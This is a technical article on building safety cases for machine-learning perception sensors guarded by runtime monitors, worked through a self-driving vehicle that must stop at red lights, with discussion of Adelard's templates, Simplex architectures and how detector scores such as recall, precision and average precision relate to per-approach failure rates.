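# Sensor performance and system performance in the safety case for a guarded autonomous system

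## The sensor, the guard and the case that must be made for them

Autonomous vehicles, drones and aircraft need up-to-date information about their surroundings. Much of it comes from machine-learning software, which engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. For example, a trained neural network turns a camera's grid of coloured pixels into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian at the kerb or a red light ahead. Here, "sensor" means the measuring device together with the software that interprets its signal.

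Showing that such a sensor is reliable enough on its own is very hard. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Nobody can write a full specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so testers have nothing complete to check the network against. Engineers can rarely trace why a network produced a given output. Images vary in too many ways for any test to cover them all. And networks are often wrong with high confidence, so their unadjusted confidence scores can't be used to detect their failures. The survey put the best image classifier at close to 91% correct on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites one failure in a billion flight hours as commercial aviation's threshold for "extremely improbable", a rate that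 can't be compared directly with accuracy per image.

Engineers therefore often add a guard, a component that checks the sensor and raises an alarm when something looks unsafe. They then have to persuade a regulator or an owner that the sensor and guard together are good enough. They do this with a safety case, a document that presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

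*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) sets out what a safety case for a guarded sensor might look like. Adelard, a London safety consultancy, produced the report for Dstl, the research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence. It was written with two fairly modest machines in mind, a transport vehicle carrying equipment over roads and grass, and a surveillance drone. Four of its five authors had already looked at self-driving road vehicles in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019), which argued that the technology lacked validated standards and that trial mileage alone was unlikely to prove safety. It also said that nobody knew whether the traditional remedy, several diverse layers of defence, was practicable for machine learning. The 2021 templates take up that question, and they separate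 evidence about the sensor from evidence about the sensor with its guard and evidence about the whole system. The templates had not been applied to a specific vehicle when the report came out, so they are best read as a framework to build on.

### A vehicle that must stop at red lights

One example of an autonomous system is a vehicle that drives itself through a town. Its sensor is a forward camera plus an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object in an image and labels it.

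For the guard, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest satellite positioning (GPS) together with a map of traffic lights. If the map shows a light ahead and the detector reports none, something is probably wrong, and the guard raises an alarm. The alarm triggers a recovery action, in this case a cap on the vehicle's speed. The vehicle's route planner, brakes and tyres then determine whether a correct alarm leads to a stop before the line. The guarded system is the sensor, guard and recovery action working together inside the vehicle.

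This guard catches a light that the detector missed, but not a red light that the detector labels green, because the map shows only that a light is there. It also depends on somebody keeping the map up to date.

Recovery actions range from briefly overriding the steering or reducing speed to stopping or returning to the starting point. A vehicle may also switch to another sensor. If all its sensors fail, it needs what Adelard calls an "eyes closed" strategy, which in the simplest case is to slow down and stop. The *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), for example, describes a monitor that compares several perception models inside a zone around the vehicle and flags disagreements larger than the hazard analysis allows. In degraded operation, such as at a lower maximum speed, the monitor checks a different zone.

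Designers also have to decide when the recovery action ends. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish "latched" systems, which stay in backup mode until some release condition holds, from "unlatched" ones, which return control as soon as the machine is back in a safe state.

### Why engineers put their trust in the simpler part

Nuclear power stations have used this arrangement for decades. One system controls the reactor in normal running, and a separate one, the reactor trip system, shuts it down when measurements cross set limits. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) lists the two as separate "echelons" of defence. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan, Section 7.2, Reactor Trip System*, written for US regulators, includes in the trip system all the equipment needed to start a shutdown, from the sensors to the devices that act.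 Guidance from ONR, the British nuclear regulator, defines a safety system in much the same way. The system must detect the fault, make any decision and act, and it includes any supporting service whose failure could impair those steps.

A reactor's trip system only has to detect that a limit has been crossed and insert the control rods. Because it doesn't have to run the reactor well, it can be far simpler than the plant it protects, and engineers can examine it far more thoroughly.

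A guard is harder to keep simple once it uses computers. Preckshot explains that in older analogue equipment, failures common to several parts usually came from slow processes such as corrosion, and that this could no longer be assumed once software was used. A guard also needs its own safety case. Britain's Sizewell B reactor got two protection systems, one based on computers and one not. According to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, inspectors would not consent to the use of the computer-based system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case for it.

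In computing, this idea is known by Lui Sha's phrase "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one, Bubble Sort, that has been proved correct. The fast program runs inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a quick check confirms whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if a timer runs out first, Bubble Sort sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

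Sha's Simplex architecture applies the same reasoning to machines that move. Often nobody can tell whether a command from a complex controller is correct, but it is still safe to execute if the resulting state stays within limits from which a simple, trusted controller can recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft inside the region that a secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which have more than 25 years of service behind them. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) describe a further benefit of simplicity in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. A component may be so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that engineers can plausibly claim it has no faults.

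Control engineers now call this family of designs run-time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student F-16 pilot passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed no model of the pilot. That is the great attraction of the approach, because verifying the guard gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers needn't repeat the work each time the controller changes. (The same authors add that run-time assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.)

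This advantage carries over only partly to a machine-learning sensor. The F-16 system had trustworthy measurements of the aircraft's position. Ferreira and colleagues point out that traditional monitors check a machine's decisions and often rely on its perception being correct. When the perception itself is in doubt, the guard has no trusted reference to compare it with. Nobody has a way to confirm that an image contains no red light as easily as a program can confirm that a list is in order. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. So the guard has to test something related, such as the vehicle's position or the plausibility of an output.

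The Adelard example keeps machine learning out of its guards, on the ground that the guard needs more assurance than the sensor does. This choice reduces performance. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck, and derives conditions under which a monitor may use machine-learning outputs, which is normally forbidden, and still keep its formal guarantee.

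### Environment, health and behaviour

Bloomfield and colleagues sort guards by what they watch.

An environment guard checks whether conditions are within limits. Large departures are easy to detect; a photocell, for example, can detect when it is too dark to fly a drone. Subtle departures require more complex methods. One method trains the network to produce a confidence value *c*, between 0 and 1, alongside its prediction *p*. During training, the software scores the blend *cp* + (1 − *c*)*y*, where *y* is the right answer. A low *c* moves the blend towards the right answer and so reduces the penalty for a mistake, while a separate penalty on low *c* keeps the value from falling to zero. After training, a low *c* tends to mark inputs unlike the training data. Although *c* lies between 0 and 1, it isn't a probability, and engineers have to find the alarm threshold by testing, both initially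 and after every change to the model.

A health guard looks for signs that the model is under stress. The Adelard example is attribution-based confidence, which estimates how much each feature of the input contributes to the output, then generates altered inputs, changing influential features more often than minor ones. The confidence is the share of altered inputs for which the model gives its original answer. "Health" is a slightly loose label, since the method treats the model as a black box and does not examine its internal state. The method also cannot replace an environment guard, because a model may give the same stable but wrong answer to a cluster of unfamiliar images.

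A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against known bounds. Examples are the map check on traffic lights and a speed limit that falls in bad weather. Such guards work best where developers know what normal values look like. They work less well on the raw outputs of a neural network, because a small change in the image can change the output greatly, and the guard will not detect this if each output is within bounds.

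Dario and colleagues instead classify monitors by threat. One class checks whether the system is within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. Another rejects inputs that differ from the training data. A third uses the model's internal states or outputs to detect anomalous behaviour. Adelard's environment guard spans the first two classes, and its health and behaviour guards fall roughly into the third. The finer division is useful because a model may cope with an unfamiliar scene and fail on an ordinary one. For example, a fog detector doesn't help when the network misses a red light in clear weather.

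### Is a guard feasible at all?

Bloomfield and colleagues want designers to establish early whether they can find a region of operation that is both safe and effective, and describe it in terms that are easier to assure than the machine learning itself. They also want an early answer on whether the system can detect that it is leaving that region and act on that.

Safety is easy to achieve if the system doesn't have to be useful. Ferreira and colleagues compare a factory robot with a car. The robot can stay clear of people by comparing its braking distance with the distance to whatever its laser senses. A car that braked to a halt for every sensed object would be of little use, and the laser can't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. Traffic lights pose the same problem. A vehicle that treated every mapped light as red would be easy to verify but hardly worth running. Capping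 the speed only when the detector reports no light restores most of the usefulness, but it doesn't protect against the detector reading a red light as green.

The second question is whether the alarm comes early enough. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. A vehicle at speed *v*, a distance *d* from the line, with maximum braking *a*, can stop in time only if *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*. If a time *t* passes between the alarm and full braking, the condition becomes *vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*. At 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs roughly 20 metres to stop, or about 34 with a one-second delay. With that delay, a correct alarm 25 metres from the line would come too late.

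Reactor designers face the same constraint. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a reactor that shuts down when too much water collects in a certain tank. The control rods can go in only if the tank has enough room left, so the shutdown must start before the tank gets too full.

### Errors and demands

A false positive is a "yes" where the right answer is "no", and a false negative is the reverse. The terms mean different things for the sensor and the guard, so using them in a safety case without specifying which one is meant can confuse readers.

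| | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor ("there is a red light") | Reports a red light where there is none | Fails to report a red light |
| Guard ("something is wrong") | Raises an alarm although the sensor is right | Stays silent although the sensor is wrong |

A sensor's false negative can send the vehicle through a junction, and a false positive can also be dangerous because it can make the vehicle brake sharply in moving traffic. A guard's false positives mostly reduce useful operation, although the Adelard authors warn that a guard that intervenes too often can make the wider system unsafe. Reactor protection systems use several sensors and trip channels partly so that one faulty relay doesn't shut down a healthy plant.

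A demand, or encounter, is one occasion on which the system must respond correctly, in this case one approach to a red light. The camera takes many images during each approach. Missing the light in one image may do no harm if the sensor detects the light in the next, and a hundred misses may all occur during the same approach. The error rate per image is therefore not the failure rate per demand, and Bloomfield and colleagues identify relating the two as an open technical issue for these sensors.

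### One fragment of a safety case

The Adelard templates use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is an assertion about the system or part of it. Evidence is the factual basis, such as test results or design documents. An argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Claims at the top of a case, such as "the system is adequately safe", are too vague to test, so engineers break them into smaller ones until evidence can support or refute each directly. A side claim states why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument.

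In the monitor template, the claim that the guarded sensor has some property P rests on claims about the sensor, the guard and the recovery action. For the red-light vehicle the fragment could run like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim (property P) | On mapped town roads in daylight, the guarded system fails to stop for a red light on no more than a stated share of demands |
| Claim about the sensor | The detector reports a stated share of red lights early enough for the vehicle to brake |
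| Claim about the guard | The guard raises an alarm within a stated time when the map shows a light and the detector reports none |
| Claim about the recovery action | After an alarm, the vehicle slows to the capped speed within a stated distance |
| Side claim | If those three claims hold, P holds |
| Evidence | Detector tests on road images, a survey of the map, braking trials |
| A defeater | A road crew has put up a light that the map lacks |

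Bloomfield and colleagues consider the structure unremarkable and write that the difficulty lies in the reasoning behind the side claim. The example supports this, because all three lower claims can be true while P is false. Suppose the detector misses a red light, the guard raises its alarm and the vehicle slows as claimed. If the detector keeps missing the light, the vehicle drives through the junction at reduced speed, because nothing in the fragment requires it to stop.

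Component scores are most often overused in this side claim. Suppose the detector misses one red light in ten and the guard catches nine in ten of the detector's errors. The product, one failure in a hundred, describes the system only if three conditions hold. The guard's figure must refer to missed red lights on the road in question, not to an easier mixture of errors from a test set. Both figures must count approaches, not images, and every alarm must end in a stop. The side claim must also address common-cause failure, in which one cause disables both components, as fog would with a camera and a guard that relied on the same images.

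Defeaters can challenge such a fragment in two ways. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a trial in which the guarded vehicle ran a red light. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that the testers collected all their images in dry weather. Adelard records both kinds in the case itself, where a reviewer can see which doubts the engineers have answered with new evidence and which remain.

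## Writing a claim for each level and choosing a measure that fits it

A claim that a detector finds "a stated share of red lights" is of no use until somebody fills in the share. To set it, engineers start from the harm, decide how often they can tolerate it, and work down to what each part must achieve. This is safer than starting from the detector's published scores and looking for a claim they would support.

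### Working down from the hazard

The hazard here is that the vehicle enters a junction on red. This describes the vehicle's behaviour and doesn't mention a camera or network. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) points out that safety goals in this form don't specify which shortcoming causes the dangerous event. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, likewise separates analysis of the system from analysis of the AI.

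*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes breaking requirements down in tiers, from the vehicle to its subsystems to their components. The requirements at each tier have to preserve the intent of those above. Engineers also have to explain why the lower requirements are sufficient, because recording a link between requirements doesn't show that they are.

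Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, complain that the Adelard templates leave this explanation out. The templates contain an example claim about crashes per million miles and another about the share of images in which a detector finds traffic lights, but they do not show how the detector's share affects the crashes. To supply the link, Salay and colleagues pair a driving situation with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. They call such a pair a hazardous misperception pattern. For the red-light vehicle, the situation is an approach to a red light with traffic crossing. The error sequence is any run of images that leaves the route planner without a correct "red" until it is too late to brake. In outline, the crash rate from this pattern is a product:

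crash rate = (rate of the situation) × (probability of the error sequence in that situation) × (probability of a crash, given both)

Each factor becomes a claim with its own evidence, and only the middle claim describes the detector. The method assumes that everything else in the vehicle works as designed, so a real budget has to allow for failures in other parts, such as the brakes.

The figures in this example derivation are invented. The owner will tolerate one crash from this hazard in 10 million miles, and one entry on red in ten ends in a crash, so the vehicle may enter on red once in a million miles. It meets a red light every two miles, and each red light is a demand on the guarded system, so the system may fail on one demand in 500,000. Half of that allowance goes to the planner, the brakes and the recovery action. The other half goes to the guarded sensor, which may therefore fail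 on one demand in a million. The sensor fails when the planner receives neither a timely "red" nor a timely alarm.

The last step depends on the kind of error. Suppose that, after an alarm, the vehicle now stops at the mapped line unless the detector reports green, and that the guard's coverage of missed lights is 99%. Missed lights and red lights read as green each get half of the guarded sensor's allowance, or one in 2 million. Since the guard lets through one missed light in a hundred, the detector may miss one in 20,000. A red light read as green raises no alarm, so the detector alone must keep that error to one in 2 million. Fairfield and Urmson note in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, an early paper from Google, that only a camera can perceive a light's state.

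| Level | Claim, per approach to a red light | Conditions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded system | Enters on red at most once in 500,000 | Mapped town roads, daylight, up to 50 km/h | 90% |
| Guarded sensor | Gives neither "red" nor an alarm in time at most once in 1,000,000 | The same, with an up-to-date map | 95% |
| Sensor, missed light | Reports no light in time at most once in 20,000 | The same roads, light and speeds | 98.3% |
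| Sensor, misread light | Reports red as green at most once in 2,000,000 | The same roads, light and speeds | 98.3% |

Confidence is higher for the lower-level claims because their chances of being wrong add up. The guarded sensor's claim depends on the miss rate, the misreading rate and the guard's coverage. If each of these three figures has a 1.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach about 5%.

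Deriving the numbers early also exposes a weak design early. To support the misreading claim by road testing alone, the vehicle would have to make roughly eight million approaches, or 16 million miles, without one such error. All the companies with testing permits in California together drove just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026). Hawkins and colleagues expect to find that some components can't meet their requirements. Designers then change the design, for instance by adding components, and derive the requirements again. The red-light vehicle probably needs a second check on the light's colour.

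Functional safety standards divide the burden differently, by giving each component a safety integrity level, which sets how rigorously it must be developed. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, propose that a sufficiently independent monitor should take over the level first assigned to the learned component. Engineers can then treat the learned component as if it had no safety role. This is reasonable for missed lights, but it would leave no component responsible for misread colours, because the map guard can't detect them.

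### Unit, denominator, conditions and confidence

Every figure in such a table needs a defined unit and denominator. The unit is whatever can succeed or fail, such as an image, an object, a demand or a mile. The denominator is the set of units over which the rate is calculated. A miss rate of one in 20,000 approaches to red lights becomes one in 40,000 if the denominator includes approaches to all lights and half of them are green, although the vehicle is no safer.

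The harm caused by a given failure rate depends on driving conditions. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) compares models of a vehicle whose perception fails with the same small probability in different driving states. At high speed, the failures reduced safety more in free driving than at intersections. At low speed, the order was reversed, a difference that a single perception figure for all roads would hide.

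Confidence describes how strongly the evidence supports the figure. Suppose a tester watches 18 independent approaches and the detector succeeds on all of them. A detector with a true success rate of only 95% would do the same about 40% of the time, so the test supports a claim of "at least 95%" with 60% confidence. For 95% confidence, the tester would need 59 successes in a row.

### Adelard's examples at three levels

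For each of their three levels of evidence, Bloomfield and colleagues give example claims, which they call "rather speculative". They offer them to illustrate the gap between the measures a safety case needs and the ones that testers usually report. The traffic-light and whole-vehicle entries look like this:

| Level | Evidence | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | On traffic-light images, the detector YOLOv3 has a recall of at least 0.87 and a precision of at least 0.85 | It correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them |
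| Sensor with guard | A test combined YOLOv3 with GPS and a map of traffic lights | The system correctly identifies 95% of traffic lights in Vitória, with 60% confidence |
| Whole system | Test vehicles had 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles | The vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence |

Recall is the share of real lights that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. A disengagement occurs when a vehicle under test gives up automated control or its human driver takes over.

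The report accepts scores on general collections of photographs as evidence that the software is well made and fast enough, giving 20 images a second as an example. But it says these scores are unlikely to support a claim about the quality of predictions in a particular application, because the photographs are unlikely to resemble the place where the vehicle will work.

### The study behind the Vitória claim

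The test with GPS and a map comes from *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues, 2019), a Brazilian study that used a converted Ford Escape. The researchers first drove the car along the route by hand while it recorded camera images and laser scans. Software estimated each traffic light's position from these recordings, and a person then deleted false entries and lights that did not apply to the route.

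In use, the software starts looking for a mapped light when the car is within 100 metres of it. It projects the light's position onto the camera image and draws a circle around it to allow for errors in the car's estimate of its own position. It discards every detection centred outside the circles, then takes the colour of the detection nearest to a mapped position. If none is left, the output is "off" and the car slows to a stop.

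The map therefore improves the sensor by filtering out irrelevant lights, and also acts as a guard through the "off" rule. The term "GPS guard", used in the Adelard examples, leaves out some of the parts. Possatti and colleagues found GPS alone too inaccurate, so the car corrects its position by matching laser scans against a second stored map. A safety case that relied on their results would have to include the laser scanner and both maps among its conditions.

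The researchers tested the system by replaying five recorded drives. They measured what it read, and no car had to brake in response to a reading. The results are therefore evidence for a claim about the guarded sensor, but they can't show that the guarded system stops.

Without the map, the detector's performance varied widely with the test images. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, was just over 0.85 on a German test set, 0.51 on one from San Diego and 0.55 on the team's own images from Vitória. Adelard calculated that, with the map, the system correctly identified 96% of red lights within 100 metres.

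### 87% of what?

The sensor claim restates a recall of 0.87 as "87% of images", but recall is the share of lights detected, and one image may show several. Suppose 100 images show four lights each and the detector misses 52 lights, or 13%. It detects every light in 87 images if the misses all fall in the same 13, but in only 48 if each miss falls in a different image. Recall is 0.87 in both cases, so it doesn't determine the share of images in which every light is detected. The claim also omits precision, and at a precision of 0.85 roughly one report in seven is false.

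The 96% figure has a similar problem. The tallies that Possatti and colleagues published add up to 4,105 images in which the relevant light was red, and the system read 3,937 of them correctly. The 96% is therefore a share of images, not of red lights. One drive contributed 1,336 of the images, which is more than a minute of recording at the camera's 16 images a second. The car presumably spent much of that time waiting at the light, where the reading is easiest. A claim about whole approaches can't simply use the 96%, and how to get from images to approaches is a separate problem.

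In another of the Adelard examples, the evidence fits the claim better. The claim is that the system detects red lights from beyond the vehicle's stopping distance, and the evidence is that it detected every red light in the test within 1.6 seconds and at least 80 metres away. Each approach to a light counts as one case, and the detection distance bears directly on whether the car can stop. On the study's four shorter drives, which contained five approaches, the first correct reading came between 84 and 100 metres from the light. At 50 km/h, a car with the braking and one-second delay assumed earlier needs less than 35 metres to stop, so those distances are ample. At 100 km/h it would need about 105 metres, so even the longest of them would be too short.

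Even so, five approaches are very few, and a first correct reading may not last. When the researchers raised the detector's confidence threshold from 0.2 to 0.5, the readings became "fickle", and in one approach the first correct reading came only 59 metres from the light.

### From one avenue to a city

The claim for the sensor with its guard covers the traffic lights of Vitória, but Possatti and colleagues recorded all their mapping and test drives on a single avenue, which the claim should name. They chose the avenue because it is confusing, with separate lights for turning and for going straight on, so the test was hard in one respect. But they excluded rain, snow and the effects of different lighting from the scope of their work, and the Adelard report acknowledges in a footnote that the study gave few details of the conditions.

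The detector's recall varied widely between sets of images. At the 0.5 threshold, it was 0.87 on the German images, the same as in Adelard's sensor claim, but 0.57 on the images from Vitória, Brazil. The researchers had trained the detector on German and Californian images and kept the Brazilian ones for testing. (The Adelard report lists the Brazilian images as training data, which would make the drop more surprising.) Unfamiliar streets can't fully explain the drop, though, because recall on the Californian test set was even lower, at 0.55.

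Training data very similar to the test data can have the opposite effect. Bloomfield and colleagues also review an earlier study by Jensen, Nasrollahi and Moeslund of YOLO on the same Californian collection. The best average precision in that study was 0.885, but the models that did best had trained on a sequence much like the test images. A reader who knew only that score would expect far too much of the detector on a new road.

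Bloomfield and colleagues handle the problem partly by restricting where the vehicle drives itself. In addition to the Vitória claim, they claim that the vehicle drives itself only within the city and that its maps are adequately up to date. This is sound practice as long as the permitted area is no larger than the area the evidence covers.

### Disengagements and crashes

The example claim for the whole system allows at most 89 crashes per million miles, but the evidence contains no crashes. The best Californian manufacturer of 2019 reported 76 disengagements per million miles. The usual 95% upper limit for 110 events at that rate is about 89 per million miles, so the example appears to count every disengagement as a crash.

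This is partly cautious. Bloomfield and colleagues mention simulations by Google's Waymo which suggest that only about one manual disengagement in five would have ended in a collision without the driver. But the count leaves out sensor failures that nobody noticed and crashes in which nobody took over, and some manufacturers did not report takeovers that they judged unnecessary. The rate also falls when a company tests on motorways or when its drivers come to trust the car. So 89 is not a dependable upper limit on crashes. Even if it were, it would be a poor result, since the Adelard report gives two figures for human drivers in the United States, about 2 and 4.7 crashes per million miles.

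California has since dropped disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The old rule covered every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* dates the adoption of the new rules to 28 April 2026. Under these rules, manufacturers report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably. This is closer to a count of failures, but it is still not a count of crashes.

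Another part of the rules may be more useful for the red-light hazard. Inside Global Tech reports that, since 1 July 2026, police officers in California can issue a notice to the manufacturer when they see an autonomous vehicle apparently break a traffic law. Notices for running red lights would record the hazard itself, but only in cases that an officer saw.

### Errors that a single score treats alike

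A system with a map of traffic light locations can treat a light it fails to detect as red. The car slows, perhaps unnecessarily, and loses time. This fallback doesn't catch a red light misread as green, because the output looks normal. Possatti and colleagues call this "by far the worst" error, since it could take the car into the middle of a busy junction.

The system got a red light wrong in 168 images. It reported "off" in 144 of them, which would have made the car stop, no light to consider in 11, and green in 13. The false greens matter most for the hazard. They occurred in 13 of 4,105 images, or 0.3%, a rate that cannot be worked out from the overall score of 96%. The researchers add that the false greens were brief and occurred far from the light, where the car would still have had time to correct them. That is reassuring about this avenue, but the same claim would need separate evidence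 elsewhere.

Precision is no better a guide. Adelard calculates a precision of 0.94 for green readings, but 146 of the 159 wrong green readings occurred where no relevant light was in range, so the figure does not mean that one green reading in seventeen is really a red light.

The "off" rule would have made the car begin to slow at some green lights, because the system gave "off" in between 5% and 6% of green-light images. Unexpected braking can be dangerous in traffic, so assuming red still carries risk. The researchers made a similar trade-off when they merged yellow with red. They had too few yellow examples to train a separate class, and they preferred a car that stops at yellow to one that drives on.

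Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing two claims, one for the detector's overall performance and another for how often it mistakes red for green. The derivation from the hazard also supports separate claims, because with a map guard that catches 99% of missed lights, the vehicle can tolerate a hundred times as many misses as misreadings.

### Matching measures to claims

| Claim | Measure that fits | Common misfit |
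|---|---|---|
| The vehicle rarely enters a junction on red | Entries on red per approach to a red light, on the stated roads | Disengagements per mile |
| The guarded sensor gives "red" or an alarm in time | Approaches with neither before the last braking point, per approach to a red light | Share of images read correctly |
| The detector rarely misses a red light | Approaches with no timely report, per approach to a red light | Recall per light, or average precision |
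| The detector rarely reads red as green | Approaches on which a false green lasts until braking is too late, per approach to a red light | Overall accuracy, or precision for green |
| The detector is fast enough | Images per second on the vehicle's own computer and camera | Speed on a more powerful machine |

The last row is the easiest to satisfy, but it still needs care. YOLOv3 could process about 21 images a second on the Brazilian car's graphics card, but the camera delivered only 16.

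Engineers can keep using a well-chosen measure once the vehicle is in service. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes attaching safety performance indicators to individual claims to check whether the assumptions behind those claims still hold. For the map guard, a suitable indicator might be the number of lights that the detector reports but the map lacks, per thousand approaches. A rise would warn the operator that the map is going out of date, possibly before the detector misses one of the new lights.

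## From detector scores to missed encounters

The red-light claims are rates per approach, but testers usually score a detector per image or per object. Those scores are still useful, as long as the engineer using them knows what each one counts and leaves out.

### Scores for a yes-or-no answer

Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if it detects a red light in an image and "no" if it doesn't. Its outputs on a test set fall into four groups: true positives (TP, a correct "yes"), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN, a correct "no") and false negatives (FN). The common scores are ratios of these counts.

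Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, (TP + TN) / all. It does not distinguish misses from false reports, and it depends heavily on how common red lights are. If one image in twenty shows a red light, a program that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but misses every red light.

Recall, TP / (TP + FN), leaves out false reports, so a program that always answers "yes" has perfect recall. It also counts a light missed at 90 metres the same as one missed at 40. Precision, TP / (TP + FP), leaves out misses. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), where *p* is precision and *r* is recall. Swapping *p* and *r* doesn't change the score, so a classifier with a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.77 gets the same F1 as one with a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.99, although the second misses 23 times as many lights. A variant called Fβ helps by treating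 recall as β times as important as precision, but somebody then has to justify the choice of β.

Precision also depends on the share of test images that are positive. On 1,000 images, half of which show a red light, a classifier with a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.85 finds 435 of the 500 lights. Those 435 make up 85% of its "yes" answers, so it also answered "yes" to about 77 of the 500 images without a light. Its false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is therefore about 0.15.

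If the same classifier runs on 10,000 images from an ordinary drive, 5% of which show a red light, it again finds 435 of 500. But 9,500 images now have no red light, and at the same false positive rate the classifier flags about 1,460 of them. Precision falls to 435 out of roughly 1,890, or 0.23.

| Score | Half the images positive | 5% of images positive |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| False positive rate | 0.15 | 0.15 |
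| Precision | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.85 |

If a share *q* of the images is positive and the false positive rate is *f*, precision is *qr* / (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*). The classifier is the same in both columns, but on the drive more than three in four of its reports are false. Accuracy hardly changes, and it's lower than the accuracy of the program that always answers "no".

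A precision of 0.23 is still much better than guessing, which would give 0.05 here. Guessing gives a precision of 0.5 only when half the cases are positive, so Bloomfield and colleagues are slightly wrong to treat an R-precision of 0.5 as no better than random. R-precision is the precision at the setting where a classifier gives exactly as many "yes" answers as there are positives.

The calculation assumes that the drive contains the same kinds of image as the test set, only in different proportions. It also requires a countable set of negatives. An object detector draws boxes, and nobody can count the places in an image where it correctly drew none, so it has no false positive rate in this sense. False boxes per image or per mile is a better figure for estimating its errors on the road.

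### One threshold at a time

A classifier usually computes a score between 0 and 1 for each image and outputs "yes" when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more lights but produces more false reports. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing. Unlike precision, the curve doesn't depend on the share of positive images, which is a great advantage.

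But the area is an average over every threshold, including many that no vehicle could use. Suppose classifier A finds 80% of red lights with no false reports, and beyond that point its curve runs straight to the corner where it reports a red light in every image. Classifier B's curve rises in a straight line to a recall of 100% at a false positive rate of 20%. Both areas are 0.9. Yet B can find every red light if the vehicle can tolerate a false report on one in five images without a red light, while A can find every one only by reporting a red light in every image.

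Average precision has the same limitation because it is the area under a curve of precision against recall, and precision depends on the share of positives. A safety claim concerns the detector as installed, with one fixed threshold, so Bloomfield and colleagues consider precision and recall at that threshold more relevant than the area under any curve.

Comparing two detectors at the same numerical threshold isn't a fair test either. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) ran three perception systems at a threshold of 0.1 and noted that this gave each one a different balance of precision and recall. The confidence score itself can also be ambiguous. In YOLO, the detector family behind Adelard's traffic-light figures, confidence combines the probability that an object is present with how well the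 box fits it. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that the box fits perfectly but there is only an even chance of a light, or that a light is certainly present but the box fits poorly.

Bloomfield and colleagues also describe two scores for systems that can take a safe action when the classifier is unsure. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong with confidence above the threshold, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share it gets right with confidence above the threshold. On a German traffic sign dataset, some methods kept the remaining error rate below 0.1% and the remaining accuracy rate above 80%. The two rates need to be read together because a classifier that is never confident has a remaining error rate of zero.

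### Boxes, overlap and mean average precision

An object detector also has to put its box in the right place. Testers usually measure the fit by intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no overlap. A prediction counts as correct if its IoU exceeds some threshold, often 0.5.

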